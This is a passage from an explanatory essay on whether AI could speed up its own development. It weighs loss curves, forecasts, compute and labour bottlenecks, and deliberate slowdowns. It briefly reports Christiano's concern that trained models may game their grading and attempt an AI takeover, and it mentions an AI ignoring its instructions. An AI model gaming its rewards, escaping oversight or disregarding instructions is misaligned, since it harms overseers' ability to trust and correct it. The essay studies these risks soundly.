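OpenAI calls this log-perplexity and measured it for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to give AI companies a common measure for deciding when to slow down. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him explaining that the need for this measure was urgent enough to outweigh the disadvantage of informing competitors.

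Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and has risen by about 17% a year since. On these slopes, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

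This striking change doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, a new model known as Spud combined two years of research at once. OpenAI could then use the computing power it had built up in the meantime for several larger training runs. On this account, people did most of the work and the chart shows OpenAI catching up.

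If the catch-up account is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas it could continue or get steeper if AI is finding the improvements. So far there are too few models after the break to tell which explanation is correct.

Other measures of OpenAI's models haven't broken their trends in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December about this gap. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests where it can write at length.

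### Counting discoveries

Another way to avoid benchmarks is to check whether real-world discoveries are being made faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery.

The advantage of this approach is that a new theorem or security flaw is useful in itself, and its discovery doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. But a simple count gives a 1% speed-up the same weight as the invention of the transformer. AI companies also keep many of their best algorithms secret, so their research could speed up a lot before any public record showed it. Conversely, a burst of new theorems would show that AI is good at mathematics, but not that AI companies are building better models faster. The study came out in August, so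 it can't reflect models released since.

### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted most strongly. In 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model.

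Daniel Kokotajlo and the other forecasters in his group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, previously gave this a 50% chance before 2029. The group's members also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

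Their methods give somewhat different dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own gains | Mid-2028 |

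The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, the earliest date loses most of its support. The full model also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues add the assumption of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. But several of the simpler methods could give dates that are too late, because they assume no further acceleration from automation.

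Forecasters had underestimated recent progress. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A large revision after such a miss is reasonable, but a forecast that changes by more than a year in three months can easily change again.

Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, whose prediction of a slow takeoff once seemed moderate, said in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover, in which AI systems seize control, is different from a takeoff. He worried that models rewarded for high scores in training may learn to game the grading instead of helping people. That could end badly even if AI progress never starts to accelerate itself, although faster progress would leave less time to correct the problem.

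### How much is due to planning

None of these measurements separates planning from other abilities. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the index behind it can rise because models know more or make fewer slips. Pretraining loss is even less informative about planning, since a model may predict code better because it had better data, a better network design or more computing power.

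Loss can also fail to reflect improvements that matter for planning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which probably improved o3's planning too.

The evidence is clearest for faster coding. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code per person for the spring of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Research output can grow much less than the amount of code does. If it grows as the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times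 the code only doubles output, because $8^{1/3}=2$.

If Cotra's tenfold figure is roughly right, most of the rest must come from something other than writing code. Planning could plausibly account for part of it. Claude led far more of Anthropic's work in August than in March, and leading a task requires deciding which steps to take and revising them when an experiment fails. But the agents also read faster, know more and catch more of their own mistakes. Davidson leaves open whether the surprise came from coding, from better performance at research or from something else.

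There is much less evidence that AI has become better at the highest level of planning, which is deciding what to work on. This was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did in August, and Mythos Preview rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions. Faster coding and cheaper experiments therefore probably explain most of AI's contribution so far, with planning inside well-defined tasks a smaller but growing part. Forecasts that extrapolate research taste depend on AI quickly improving at high-level planning, where there is the least evidence of progress.

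## What could slow or stop a takeoff

Even if agents became excellent at planning research, progress could still be held back because companies have a limited number of chips, people will keep doing part of the work, and some results take months to arrive. Better planning would greatly ease some of these constraints but barely affect others. Many sceptics accept that AI will improve quickly but doubt that the rest of the world will change as fast, which is a separate question.

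### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If agents suddenly gave a company a hundred times as much research labour, its supply of chips would stay about the same, because factories and data centres take years to build. How much this would slow a takeoff depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. Vans and drivers are complements, since a hundred drivers with one van deliver few parcels. In AI research, labour and computing power could be substitutes if careful thought reduces the number of experiments needed, or complements if every good idea still requires a large test.

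The elasticity of substitution, $\eta$, measures this. If labour $L$ and computing power $K$ have equal weight, total research effort is

$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac1\eta$$

When $\eta=1$, this becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. With computing power fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
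|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, adding labour can at most double research effort. A takeoff without extra chips would then require each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because human researchers alone could then have made AI progress explode.

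One estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other, uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If one input gets cheaper and can easily replace the other, companies buy so much more of it that its share of the budget grows. If they need both inputs in fixed proportions, its share shrinks. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages and its share of spending grew, so this model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

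Whitfill and Wu's other model counts experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than raw computing power. If computing power costs a tenth as much but the largest models need 1,000 times more of it, a full-size experiment becomes 100 times as expensive. These experiments did become more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as expected if researchers can't do without them. The estimate is −0.10, which is effectively zero (a negative value makes no economic sense) and implies that researchers and these experiments are almost perfect complements. The first model instead interprets the same spending as companies switching to computing power because it became cheaper.

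We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how reliably this works for the largest models.

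Better planning should help here, up to a point. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, only about 20 of 700 changes were useful, so an agent that could identify those in advance would have needed only about 20 tests, a thirty-fifth as many. But it could make this gain only once, because it would still have to run those 20 tests. Whitfill and Wu show that a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth the size can run 1,000 times as many, but that this doesn't change the conditions for a takeoff. Those would change only if agents kept getting better at extrapolating.

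In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many were far below that figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If leading models take this little computation to train, a company can run more experiments near their size. But a small training run may depend on many earlier experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

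### The work that people still do

If AI takes over a share $a$ of a job and does it $s$ times as fast as people, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, automating 90% of the work makes the whole job at most 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it at most 100 times as fast:

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
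|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development. If that part had taken no time and AI had given no other help, the company's work would have been only 1.35 times as fast as without AI. Any larger gain had to come from AI helping people with the work they still led.

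*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the last 5% of a process can set the speed of the whole, whether that part is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. It accepts that AI might find new ways of working that avoid these tasks. India's drug companies similarly invented much cheaper manufacturing methods in the 1990s, but this took years of trials and dealing with regulators.

The same arithmetic can also produce a sudden takeoff, even if automation proceeds at a steady pace. Suppose AI works 1,000 times as fast as people and takes over another tenth of the research every year. After five years, research is twice as fast, and after nine years it is almost 10 times as fast. After ten years it is 1,000 times as fast, because no human tasks remain to slow it down.

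The actual jump would probably be smaller. The remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest, so the last tenth may take much longer to automate than the first. Companies might also hand over some decisions before AI makes them well, which would spread the gain over time. If the supply of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only about 32-fold.

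Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also acknowledge that there is no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Research judgement is probably one of them, so better planning could remove one of the most important limits, but it wouldn't do much to speed up a legal review or a manager's approval.

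*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that applying more agents and computing power to a problem leads to more loss and repetition. Agents that coordinated their plans could avoid some of the repetition. But coordination wouldn't remove another obstacle the essay cites, the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that further progress would become harder as science understood intelligence better.

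### Data and feedback

An agent that can test a change in five minutes can complete about 105,000 tests in a year, one after another. If each test takes a week in a biology laboratory, the agent can complete 52. Running many experiments at once gives more data, but the agent still has to wait a week for the results before choosing the next set. This wait is a large part of why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and coding than in fields that depend on slow experiments.

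Fast checking also provides training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them. In programming, models can largely avoid this shortage by learning from their own checked attempts, but in biology they may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive.

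AI research is mostly on the favourable side of this divide. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the field has many measures a computer can check, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar video game. One critic replied that defining a measure that models can't exploit is most of the work. Patel answers that general improvements show up on many measures, which makes it harder for a model to do well by exploiting one of them.

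Patel also describes a study of what improved pre-training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text. Machine learning specialists can do this without being experts in law or medicine, so agents that are good at AI research might do it too. This is a good reply to the claim that every field needs its own human experts, but it doesn't show how far filtering and synthetic text can take AI once new human writing runs short.

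Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the assumption that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Patel counters that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, even though its abilities are still uneven, because improvements in learning methods tend to carry over across tasks. This seems right for many intellectual skills, but progress in medicine also depends on drug trials, and a model can't learn their results before someone runs them.

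Planning helps most when each experiment takes a lot of time or money, because a well-chosen experiment can replace several poor ones. But planning can't make cells grow faster or patients recover sooner.

### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which allows about four generations a year. To make AI 1,000 times as efficient within a year, each generation would have to be about 5.6 times as efficient as the one before. Ord showed that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, and that applies here too.

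Companies can keep improving a model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch each time, and more efficient algorithms can shorten the next training run. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a company could train an equally good model in about three weeks instead of three months. It could instead train a much better model in the full three months, or split the gain between a shorter run and a better model. Nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

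Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of the waiting may be avoidable. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips can complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days. Better planning would let a company combine more improvements in each run and prepare the next one while the current one finishes. But the company would still have to wait for the results, and a bad decision at the start could waste the whole run.

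### Algorithms that work only at larger scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. In his hypothetical example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$.

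A takeoff driven by software would have to happen with roughly the chips companies already had. Researchers might then fail to notice an algorithm that becomes useful only in training runs 100 times as large as theirs, and they couldn't benefit from it even if they did. Older algorithms would also stop gaining value, because training runs would no longer be growing. Estimates of $r$, the returns to research effort, come from years when computing power was growing, so they may be too high.

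Davidson shows how a company could correct for this. Suppose that in 2026 it trains a model with $3\times10^{25}$ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it. The new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a smaller model with the new algorithms and only its 2025 budget of $10^{25}$ operations, the old algorithms might need just $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match it. With computing power held at its 2025 level, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient.

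Davidson expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between measurements. That is plausible, but even a small correction matters when $r$ is near 1. In the example, annual growth in efficiency falls by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. This would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. More frequent measurements should need a smaller correction, and companies could publish the data needed to check this.

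### Stopping on purpose

Companies could also limit a takeoff deliberately. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures and thinks AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

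An agreement that limited models only by pretraining loss would be weak, because a company could comply and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. A single competitor that refused to take part could also undermine the agreement. Better planning by agents wouldn't obviously make these problems of trust and enforcement easier or harder to solve.

### Naam's case against an explosion

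In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) brings together many of these doubts. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

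He argues in part that research inside AI companies is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive figures for AI's output correspond to much smaller gains in progress. He also argues that steady progress has required exponentially growing resources because ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. On this view, AI could do more of the research each year without visibly speeding up progress.

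Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply a smaller gap. Even if labour accounts for only half of research effort, as in the formula $\sqrt{KL}$, the loop would have to be three to four times as strong. Naam's estimate is more pessimistic, but the inputs are uncertain enough that it isn't unreasonable.

Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks weaker, because less than six weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A late catch-up in reinforcement learning could explain part of that speedup, so his broader argument still holds, but we can no longer safely assume that AI is only keeping progress steady. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

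### Fast models and a slower world

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Naam mainly doubts that automated research would cause runaway growth. Someone could disagree with him about that and still expect hospitals, courts and power grids to change slowly.

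Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation.

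The arithmetic for drug development is the same as for automated research. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery shortens the process only from 12 years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If reform also halved the testing time, the process would take four years.

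They also have some doubts about fast progress in AI research itself. They see a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks where success is easy to check and its ability on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, leading agents wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because results in this field go out of date within months.

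Slow adoption could slow the improvement of AI models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that companies eventually have to pay for their chips with revenue from customers, and that using models in the real world shows where they fall short. Slow adoption would matter a great deal if progress took ten years, but much less if a takeoff happened within months on chips that a company had already bought, because investors would hardly have time to withdraw their money.

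Some harmful effects could also arrive sooner than the useful ones. Cyberattacks, for example, need no factories or clinical trials. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that AI systems will mostly follow instructions. If so, laws and permits would slow them down as they do people, but they might not slow down an AI that ignored its instructions.

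Harms like these don't require an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that AI safety discussions should focus so heavily on whether one will happen.
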